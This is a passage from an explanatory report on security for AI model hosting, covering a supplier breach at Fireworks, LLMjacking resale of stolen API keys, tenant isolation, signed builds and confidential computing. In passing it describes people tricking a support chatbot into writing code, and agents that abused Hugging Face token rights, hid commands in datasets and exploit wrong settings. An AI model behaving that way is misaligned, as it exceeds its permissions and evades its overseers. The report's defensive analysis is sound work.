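The second incident was a compromise through a supplier's supplier. A customer could have checked Fireworks carefully without ever hearing of the company that hosted Fireworks' development machines. Published lists of suppliers might not help either, because they may omit a company that hosts development machines if nobody expects those machines to hold customer data.

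These indirect connections quickly add to a business's risk, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose every company has a 2% chance of a serious breach each year and breaches are independent. A business with five suppliers then has about a 10% chance that at least one of them is breached. If each supplier relies on ten different suppliers of its own, the chance of at least one breach among all 55 companies is about 67%. Most of those breaches would not expose the business's data, but the business can directly inspect only its own five suppliers.

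### How thieves turn model access into money

Fireworks blames a criminal group that makes its money from LLMjacking. A single thief can use a model only to a limited extent, so the larger profits come from reselling access. The reseller typically runs a proxy that accepts buyers' requests and forwards them to the AI company with a stolen key. The buyers pay less than the normal price, and the AI company charges the owner of the key. If the owner disables the key, the reseller can switch to another without the buyers having to change anything. The buyers also take a risk, because the reseller can read their prompts and alter the answers.

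Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written with Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, describes underground markets for such credentials. In the cases Mandiant investigated in 2026, fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day at some organisations and totalled $1 million at others before they cut off access. These are the worst cases, and Google, which sells security services, has published no average. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports $100,000 bills "in minutes", whereas Google's figure is for a day.

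A bill of $100,000 a day implies resale or heavy automation. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that buys 10 billion tokens. Using them in one day takes about 116,000 tokens a second, or about 2,300 simultaneous answers at 50 tokens a second each. Fewer users could run up the same bill on more expensive models. At that rate, a $1 million bill would take ten days, so some victims were probably slow to notice the theft or to find the stolen credential.

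If buyers pay a tenth of the normal price, the thieves earn $10,000 for every $100,000 billed to the victim. They pay nothing for the computing, so almost all of this is profit. Mining cryptocurrency on hijacked machines, as in the ShadowRay campaigns, also costs the thieves nothing, but it probably earns less than reselling the service. Spending limits cap the victim's loss, but a busy company's limit may have to be high.

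Thieves most often get in with stolen or exposed cloud credentials, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). These include service-account keys, GitHub tokens and *session tokens*, which keep a user logged in. A group that Google tracks as UNC6993 set up a fake application page that persuaded people to copy their session data from a real AI service and paste it into the page. The group could then act as those users without entering a password or passing a second login step, because the users had already done both.

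In simpler cases, people trick a shop's customer-support chatbot into writing code for them. In more complex ones, intruders who have found one credential search code repositories, logs and databases for more, and use service accounts that can create tokens to gain greater rights. Greig reports that some groups now only break in and pass the access to others who resell it. This makes a small supplier worth attacking even for criminals who have no use for a model themselves.

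### Whether the stated motive fits

The attribution of the Fireworks breaches to a criminal group rests on the company's own account, which Bot Mutiny says it could not check. It may also cover only the early October incident. According to Claims Journal, Fireworks said that evidence linked a criminal group to that incident but gave no information about who was responsible for the later one.

The theft of customers' API keys from evaluation jobs fits LLMjacking well, because some of those keys probably gave access to other companies' models. The unauthorised workload on the development machines could also fit, if the intruder wanted their computing power. Driving licences do not fit, because criminals can sell them for identity fraud but cannot use them to access a model. The altered extension fits partly, since developers' machines often contain AI keys.

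One group may have sought model access and taken whatever else looked valuable. Keys stolen in early October may equally have passed to other people, who chose their own targets. David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused the losses at Uber, Notion and Cursor, and Stan reported in mid-November that no group had claimed the theft. Customers should therefore not assume that an LLMjacker only wants to use AI models at their expense.

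### Breaches at other suppliers

Fireworks was one of several suppliers that reported intrusions that autumn. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) covers three others and describes hackers who steal AI access tokens for LLMjacking and use AI-assisted tools to speed up their attacks. WorkOS provides logins for other companies' software, Northflank runs customers' applications, and Trigger.dev runs their background tasks, including AI agents. Suppliers of this kind tend to hold keys for many customers. Similar methods are weak evidence that the same group carried out the attacks, because any group can look for AI keys once there is a market for them.

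Anthropic uses WorkOS for single sign-on, which shows how closely a login supplier can be connected to a major AI company. This doesn't mean that intruders reached Anthropic.

An earlier breach at Braintrust, whose software tests and monitors AI applications, had already exposed the weakness of evaluation tools. On 4 May, the company found that hackers had entered one of its AWS accounts. SecurityWeek reported that the account had probably given them the keys that Braintrust's customers use to reach AI models. Braintrust told its customers the next day to replace those keys. Like Fireworks' evaluation jobs, its software needed access to models to test them. A key stolen from a testing tool is worth as much to a thief who wants to resell model access as one stolen from the product being tested, though customers may think of the tool as less sensitive.

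## What security engineering practice recommends

Security engineers assume that any control may fail, and they try to limit the damage from each failure. Nanos and colleagues call a cloud design bad if a single mistake, such as a missed update, immediately exposes other tenants. In a better design, an intruder has to get past several independent controls, each of which gives defenders another chance to detect the intrusion.

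### Isolation between tenants

When customers run their own code on shared machines, the provider needs to isolate each customer's code. It can give each customer a container, a sandboxed kernel, a virtual machine or a whole server.

Programs in a container send their requests for files, memory and network connections straight to the host's kernel. Linux accepts more than 300 kinds of request, and a flaw in how it handles any of them may let a program escape the container.

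A *sandboxed kernel* is an extra layer between the container and the host's kernel. The best-known one, Google's gVisor, handles most of the container's requests itself and passes only a few to the host. Programs that open many small files run noticeably slower under gVisor, but a model server may lose little speed because it does most of its work on the GPU. The protection is weaker for GPU work, because gVisor forwards GPU requests to NVIDIA's driver on the host, and a malicious container can still try to exploit that driver. A sandboxed kernel may also not help against a flaw like NVIDIAScape, because the vulnerable helper program runs outside the container.

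An intruder who takes over a virtual machine's kernel still has to break through the *hypervisor*, the program that runs the virtual machines. The hypervisor offers an attacker much less to exploit than a full kernel does. Nanos and colleagues found in tests that platforms relying only on containers were much less secure than those that put every container inside a virtual machine. They still consider virtual machines risky as the only barrier between tenants on a server.

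With dedicated hardware, each tenant gets whole servers. The largest AI developers generally rent GPUs this way and give the cloud company's staff read-only access to the systems. Tenants still share networks, storage and management systems. Most servers contain a *baseboard management controller*, a small computer that can restart or reinstall the server even when the server's operating system is down. Nanos and colleagues found networks of these controllers that tenants could reach.

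| Boundary | What tenants still share | How it tends to fail | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Kernel, drivers, hardware | Flaw in the kernel or container software | Almost none |
| Sandboxed kernel | Drivers, hardware | Flaw in the sandbox or GPU driver | Slower file and network access |
| Virtual machine | Hypervisor, hardware | Flaw in the hypervisor | Memory, slower starts, more systems to update |
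| Dedicated server | Networks, storage, management systems | Wrong network settings, altered firmware | Idle capacity |

Idle capacity can be the largest of these costs. Suppose a server with eight GPUs costs $20 an hour, and each customer needs three GPUs. Two customers in virtual machines can share the server, at $3.33 an hour per GPU in use. A customer with a server to itself pays $6.67 per GPU in use, because the other five are idle.

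None of these boundaries separates customers who send prompts to the same copy of an inference server. Only the server's bookkeeping keeps their data apart, and the fuzzing tests on vLLM and SGLang showed that this bookkeeping can fail. A provider can run a separate copy for a hospital or a bank, but it can't batch that customer's requests with anyone else's, so each answer costs more.

If each tenant has its own control plane, a tenant can't see the names of other tenants' programs or change settings that affect those tenants. But the provider then has to run and update dozens of control planes, and the vCluster case showed that separate control planes aren't enough for tenants who share machines. Cluster-wide software, such as the program that manages the GPUs, also has to be separate for each tenant, or a flaw in it will affect all of them.

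A server also needs cleaning before the next tenant gets it. *Clean reprovisioning* means erasing the disks, reinstalling the operating system and the firmware (the built-in software of components such as the network card), and replacing every credential the server held. If this takes an hour and the server changes hands once a week, the provider loses about 0.6% of its capacity. For a service that rents out machines by the hour, cleaning would take up half the time, so such services usually keep tenants in virtual machines and never give them access to the firmware. Reinstalling the firmware can also fail unnoticed, since altered firmware may report that it accepted the new version when it didn't. A chip that measures the firmware at startup can reveal this if someone compares its measurements with the correct ones.

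Every software boundary depends on updates. Nanos and colleagues advise GPU clouds to join an NVIDIA programme that gives members advance notice of flaws, so that they can have a fix ready on the day a flaw becomes public. They also offer a free tool that compares a cluster's software with the oldest safe versions. Providers can pay outsiders to find the remaining problems, but Nanos and colleagues knew of only one neocloud, Together AI, that did so through a paid programme.

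### Identity, network and admission controls

*Least privilege* means giving every person and program only the rights their work requires. An operator can record what a program does for a few weeks and then remove the rights it never used. This occasionally breaks a task that runs only once a quarter, which is one reason teams put it off. This method also can't remove a dangerous right that a program needs. For example, Kubernetes nodes must be able to request tokens for the programs they run, and the agents at Hugging Face used that right.

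A *workload identity* lets a program prove what it is without a stored key. The platform that starts the program gives it a signed token, which the program presents to another service, such as a storage service. That service checks the signature and returns a credential that is valid for perhaps an hour. A thief who copies the credential can use it only until it expires, whereas the master key that LiteLLM accidentally published in May 2026 still worked 136 days later. Workload identities take work to set up, and an outage of the system that issues the tokens soon stops every program that relies on them. An intruder who is still inside the program can also keep requesting new credentials, as with PyPI's Trusted Publishers.

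A *default-deny network* blocks all traffic except the connections an operator has listed. Restricting incoming traffic this way would have kept strangers away from the Ray dashboards in the ShadowRay campaigns. Restricting outgoing traffic would have stopped the malicious LiteLLM versions of March 2026 from sending credentials to the attackers' address, and restricting traffic between pods limits lateral movement. Operators must update the list constantly, and a supplier that changes its network addresses can cause an outage. An intruder can also hide in permitted traffic, as the agents did when they passed commands through Hugging Face's own datasets.

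Kubernetes accepts network rules without an error even if the cluster's networking software can't enforce them. An operator should therefore try a forbidden connection and confirm that it fails.

Kubernetes has built-in admission control rules at three levels of strictness, and the middle level rejects privileged pods and pods that mount the machine's files. Operators can begin in a mode that only gives warnings, fix the programs that would break, and then switch to blocking. The rules apply only to requests that go through the control plane, so someone who already controls a node can bypass them by starting containers on it directly. Someone who can edit a namespace's labels may also be able to turn the rules off there, so few people and programs should have permission to edit them.

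### Signed builds and what they prove

A digital signature on a package shows that the holder of a particular key signed exactly those bytes. *Provenance* adds a record of where the package came from, including the source code and the build system that turned it into a finished package. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open standard for such records. Its build levels, as defined in SLSA's *Build*, work as follows:

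| Level | Requirement | What it protects against | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The build system writes a provenance record | Mistakes, such as a build from the wrong code | Forge the record easily |
| 2 | A hosted build platform writes and signs the record | Changes to the package after the build | Interfere with the build itself |
| 3 | The platform also keeps builds apart and the signing key out of their reach | Changes during the build | Exploit a flaw in the platform, or alter the source code |

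Level 1 takes little work. Reaching level 2 usually means moving to a hosted build service, and level 3 may require large changes to that service. A record protects customers only if they use a program that checks it before installation. Such a check would have rejected the LiteLLM packages that attackers uploaded with a stolen token in March 2026, because the attackers bypassed the official build system.

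In May 2026, an attack on TanStack, a family of widely used JavaScript packages, showed that valid provenance doesn't guarantee that a package is safe. StepSecurity, a company that protects build systems, attributes the attack to TeamPCP and reports that the malicious packages carried valid level 3 provenance. According to SLSA (2026), the attackers first planted code in a cache that the release process used. During a release, that code read the build machine's memory and took the token that the machine used to prove its identity. With the token, the attackers could publish packages directly and obtain genuine signatures for them. They published 84 malicious packages, and each package's provenance record correctly named TanStack's repository and release process.

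SLSA states that valid provenance did not protect users from this attack. The build system had produced the signatures, but the record can't show that an attacker controlled the system at the time. SLSA Level 3 requires that one build can't influence another, even within the same project. A poisoned cache allows such influence, so the process probably fell short of its labeled level, and a customer could not have discovered this by checking the signature.

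Other controls can cover part of the gap. A release job that uses no shared cache is harder to infect. Requiring a second person's approval helps if the build system can't grant that approval itself. Independent parties can also rebuild a package from the public source code and compare it byte for byte with the published version, which exposes anything added during the build. Many packages don't support this yet because their builds include the time of day or other details that change on each run.

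A rebuild would reproduce any malicious code in the source, so the source needs protection too. SLSA (2025) announced version 1.2 of the standard, which adds a separate set of levels for how developers write, review and manage code. According to SLSA's *What's new*, the second level concerns the history of changes and the third requires rules that the system enforces continuously. The parts of the standard that cover the build machine and a package's dependencies were still in development in November 2025. Developers can also sign model weights, but a signature doesn't show whether someone tampered with the training data.

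### Limiting what suppliers can reach

A supplier's key should give access only to the data the supplier needs and work only from the supplier's network. A customer can usually set both limits in its cloud account within an hour. The network limit can block machines that the supplier later adds at new addresses.

Giving the supplier less data protects the customer even if every other control fails. If Uber could have tested its model on 5,000 licence images, about 97% of the drivers in the Fireworks breach would not have had their data exposed. Artificial data is safer still, though a model developed using only artificial licences may do badly on real ones that are scratched or badly lit. The customer can also delete data from the supplier's systems on a fixed schedule, so that a later breach exposes less of it.

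Elastic recommends alerts on unusual credential use to catch attackers who use stolen but valid keys. Examples include a permanent key used from a network for the first time, one token used from several addresses, and a program that reads many stored passwords in quick succession. Elastic advises keeping these alerts on even for trusted programs, because an intruder may control one.

A single sign of this kind can produce too many false alarms. Suppose a supplier connects 10,000 times a day and one connection in a thousand comes from a new address. That makes ten alarms a day, and staff will soon ignore them. If one in a hundred of the connections from new addresses also reads an unusual amount of data, an alarm that requires both signs goes off about once every ten days. This combined alarm would still miss a thief who copies a few files at a time.

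A *honeytoken* is a fake key that no program uses, left where a thief would look, such as in a settings file. It avoids most false alarms because anyone who tries it is almost certainly an intruder or a curious employee. A honeytoken costs very little, but an intruder who finds a real key first may never try it.

Contracts can require a supplier to notify customers within 24 hours of *suspecting* that someone has misused its credentials, and to say which customer keys that person could have accessed. Confirmation can take weeks, as Notion found. The contract should also cover the supplier's own suppliers. However, small customers often have to accept a supplier's standard terms, and even a 24-hour deadline might have been too late for Uber. For personal data, European law already requires a supplier to inform its customer "without undue delay", but how long that allows is open to argument.

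To prepare for the compromise of a supplier, a customer needs a list of every key, account and network connection that each supplier has, and a short procedure that disables all of them. Twice a year, staff can run the procedure on one supplier's live access, measure how long it takes and see what breaks. This exercise may interrupt a service for an hour, but without it the customer may discover during an incident that its billing system depends on a key it has to revoke.

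### Confidential computing and attestation

Most of these controls assume that the company running the hardware is honest and still in control of it. *Confidential computing* is meant for customers who don't want to rely on that assumption. Processors with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP can encrypt a virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor and the host's administrator can't read. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a matching mode that protects the model and the prompts on the GPU and on their way to it.

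The customer also needs proof that this protection is switched on, which is the purpose of *attestation*:

1. The customer sends the machine a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
2. The chip computes hashes of the firmware and software that it has loaded, and signs them and the random number with a secret key that only the chip holds.
3. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the hashes against a list of approved ones.
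4. If everything matches, the customer sends the key that decrypts the model's weights or the prompts.

Confidential computing can protect data from a snooping administrator and from an intruder who has escaped a container and taken over the host. It does not help if the approved inference server has a flaw or if a thief uses a valid API key, since the protected software will still respond. Large models usually lose little speed because most of the work stays on the GPU. Maintenance is harder because each update changes the software's hashes, so customers have to approve new ones regularly, and because engineers can't inspect memory to find a fault.

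Confidential computing does not protect availability. The host still decides whether the virtual machine gets processor time, and it can pause the machine or switch it off. Intel and AMD do not claim that their designs prevent such attacks. Ransomware can also delete or encrypt a model's stored files even if the attacker cannot read them.

In 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on these systems. All three exploit a shortcut in how the processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, so someone who can watch or manipulate the memory connection can learn or alter what the machine is doing.

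- Battering RAM, from researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a device costing about $50 between the processor and an older type of memory, DDR4. It broke the protection of both Intel's SGX, an earlier confidential-computing system, and AMD's SEV-SNP.
- WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recorded DDR4 traffic with equipment costing about $1,000 and extracted an SGX attestation key.
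- TEE.fail, from a team that included some of the same researchers, did this with the newer DDR5 memory. It extracted keys from systems with Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP.

TEE.fail matters most for AI hosting. With a stolen attestation key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one, and the researchers used this to undermine NVIDIA's GPU attestation too. The attacker needs physical access to a server and administrator rights on it. A remote criminal can't do this directly, but a dishonest hosting company or data-centre employee can, and confidential computing is supposed to keep them out. Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks are outside what their products defend against.

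Customers can reduce the danger by accepting only specific chips they know are in a guarded data centre, so that a key stolen from a server elsewhere fails the check. This requires some of the trust in the hosting company that attestation was meant to replace. Confidential computing is therefore much more useful against intruders who enter over the network than against the data centre's owner.

### Official and industry guidance

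Several organisations have written guidance on applying these controls to AI systems, but little of it concerns companies that host models for others. The newest US documents use the term "super intelligence" for AI, following an executive order of 29 September 2026.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), one of NIST's two main projects, applies NIST's general security framework to AI. The preliminary draft gives each of the framework's goals a priority from 1 to 3, with separate priorities for protecting AI systems, using AI in defence and resisting attacks that use AI. It addresses availability in several places. For example, it suggests dedicated computing for services that have to respond quickly and reliably, on the grounds that queues and load balancing both have drawbacks. It also calls for tested backups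 of models.

The draft gives monitoring outside suppliers priority 1 for protecting AI systems, which fits the Fireworks breaches well. But some of its other priorities look doubtful when compared with the cases. Keeping software up to date gets priority 3 for protecting AI systems, with the comment that standard practices apply, but the audit of GPU clouds found that some providers don't follow them. The draft does give updates priority 1 for resisting attacks that use AI.

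NIST's other project is a set of *overlays*, which adapt SP 800-53, its catalogue of detailed security controls, to particular uses. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* covers five uses: assistants based on generative models, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and development. The overlays are meant to protect availability as well as secrecy and accuracy. None is devoted to running models for many customers on shared GPUs, so a hosting company would have to combine parts of several.

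NIST's progress has been slow. Its *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) sketched the first overlay in January. In May, Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reported that NIST expected drafts of the profile and the first overlay in the summer, an overlay on agents by early autumn, and final versions by 2027. When NIST updated the project's page on 20 October, the page still listed only a concept paper and the January outline.

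The newest joint guidance with CISA is a response to AI agents that get out of control. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents, from technical limits to public reporting. The agencies recommend using each machine for a single task, keeping a strict list of permitted network connections, having a fast way to stop an agent, and running regular drills. They also advise companies to expect agents to find and exploit wrong settings frequently. The guidance covers only incidents in which an agent acts without instructions, which excludes an agent directed by a ransomware gang, though most of the same controls would help against it. It focuses more on containing agents than on keeping a service running.

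NIST is still developing its guidance. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than 400 people and lists remaining work, including updating NIST's general incident response guide and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, operators and users. NIST (2026) has also published a draft catalogue of attacks on AI systems and ways to mitigate them. The draft focuses on agents and is open for comment until 18 December.

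OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software flaws, also lists the top ten risks for applications built on language models. The 2025 edition came out in November 2024, so it is largely dated. Its "unbounded consumption" entry covers denial of service, denial of wallet and attempts to copy a model by querying it many times, and another entry covers the supply chain. The list is useful for checking that a team hasn't overlooked a whole category of risk, but it isn't detailed enough to show how to configure a cluster. OWASP added a separate list for AI agents in December 2025.

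RAND, a US research institute, published five security levels for model weights in May 2024. A company at level 1 can probably stop amateurs, one at level 3 can stop organised criminals and many insiders, and level 5 is meant to withstand the most capable states that make the theft a priority. The levels concern only theft, and measures against theft sometimes conflict with availability. RAND recommends keeping weights on a small number of closely watched systems, but a service that must survive the loss of a data centre needs copies in several places.

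| Guidance | Status | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Megas and colleagues | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | Yes, including capacity and backups |
| NIST overlays | Outline of the first, January 2026 | In scope, details still to come |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Published October 2026 | Mostly indirectly |
| OWASP's list for language models | Published November 2024 | Yes, in one entry |
| RAND's security levels | Published May 2024 | No |

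None of these documents binds a private company by itself. NIST tells organisations to borrow "as many – or as few" of the overlays' suggestions as suit them. US federal agencies do have to apply SP 800-53 controls to their own systems, so the overlays may eventually apply to hosting companies through government contracts. A bank or an insurer can also make any of these lists a condition of doing business. The EU's 2022 NIS 2 directive does bind cloud companies in Europe, mainly those with at least 50 employees or more than €10 million in turnover. It requires them to manage risks to availability and to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident.

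There is little evidence that following any of this guidance reduces break-ins. RAND's levels rest on expert judgement, and NIST's drafts come from workshops and public comments. Nobody seems to have compared AI hosting companies that follow a list with similar ones that don't. Some individual controls have better support. Microsoft researchers estimated in 2023 that a second login step reduced the risk of account takeover by more than 99%. However, Microsoft sells login services, and the estimate applies to people's accounts, not to keys that programs use.

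The incidents also provide some evidence, but it is mixed. Virtual machines limited the container escapes in the audit and Hugging Face's build system blocked altered scripts, but Uber's alarms did not go off and TanStack's signatures were genuine. Companies rarely publish accounts of attacks that fail at the first barrier, so published cases probably make controls look less effective than they are.

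### Priorities for a small inference provider

A small company can't take every security step at once. One way to decide which to take first is to estimate how much loss each step would avoid in a year and divide that by the days of work it takes. The example below is a hypothetical inference provider with eight employees that rents six GPU servers from a neocloud, runs open models on vLLM behind a LiteLLM gateway, and lets customers upload their own versions of those models. The figures are invented, and a real company would substitute its own.

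| Step | Assumed effect over a year | Loss avoided | Days of work | Avoided per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close administration pages to the internet and require a second login step for staff | Chance of a $200,000 break-in falls from 10% to 2% | $16,000 | 2 | $8,000 |
| Cap spending on every key and customer account | A theft with a 10% chance costs $5,000 instead of $50,000 | $4,500 | 1 | $4,500 |
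| Accept only safetensors files and no custom code | Chance of a $300,000 break-in falls from 3% to 0.5% | $7,500 | 2 | $3,750 |
| Keep offline copies of weights and settings | An attack with a 5% chance costs $20,000 instead of $100,000 | $4,000 | 2 | $2,000 |
| Replace permanent keys and narrow programs' rights | Chance of a $300,000 break-in falls from 8% to 3% | $15,000 | 8 | $1,875 |
| Set up a default-deny network and admission rules | An intrusion with a 6% chance costs $150,000 instead of $300,000 | $9,000 | 6 | $1,500 |
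| Set alarms that page someone and practise cutting off a supplier | A key theft with a 10% chance costs $40,000 instead of $100,000 | $6,000 | 5 | $1,200 |
| Install updates every week | Chance of a $300,000 break-in falls from 7% to 3% | $12,000 | 12 | $1,000 |
| Adopt confidential computing | Chance of a $300,000 theft falls from 0.5% to 0.2% | $900 | 30 | $30 |

The first eight steps take 38 days, or about two months of one engineer's time. The savings can't simply be added up, because two steps may prevent the same break-in. Guesses like these can easily be wrong by a factor of three, so the steps in the middle of the table could change places. Closing the administration pages would still come near the top, and confidential computing would stay at the bottom.

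The provider should depart from this order when a danger is immediate. For example, it should fix a known flaw in the gateway on the first day, even though weekly updates rank eighth, and deal with any leaked key just as quickly. Setting token quotas and locking package versions, with a short wait before adopting new releases, take perhaps a day each and fit in the first week.

If most customers can convert their models to safetensors, refusing custom code saves the provider far more in work than it loses in business. If they can't, each customer's model needs its own virtual machine. Setting this up would take an assumed 25 days and avoid the same $7,500 loss, or $300 per day of work, before subtracting the cost of the extra GPU capacity. The provider could charge those customers more or send them to a larger competitor.

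Some protection depends on the neocloud, so before signing, the provider should ask whether it will get whole machines, what happens to the network card's firmware between tenants, how soon the neocloud installs urgent updates, and how quickly it will report a suspected intrusion. The provider can check some of the answers by running the free checking tool on a trial cluster. Discovering a problem after signing could mean moving six busy servers to another company, which would take much longer than asking, and the provider might not find six free ones.
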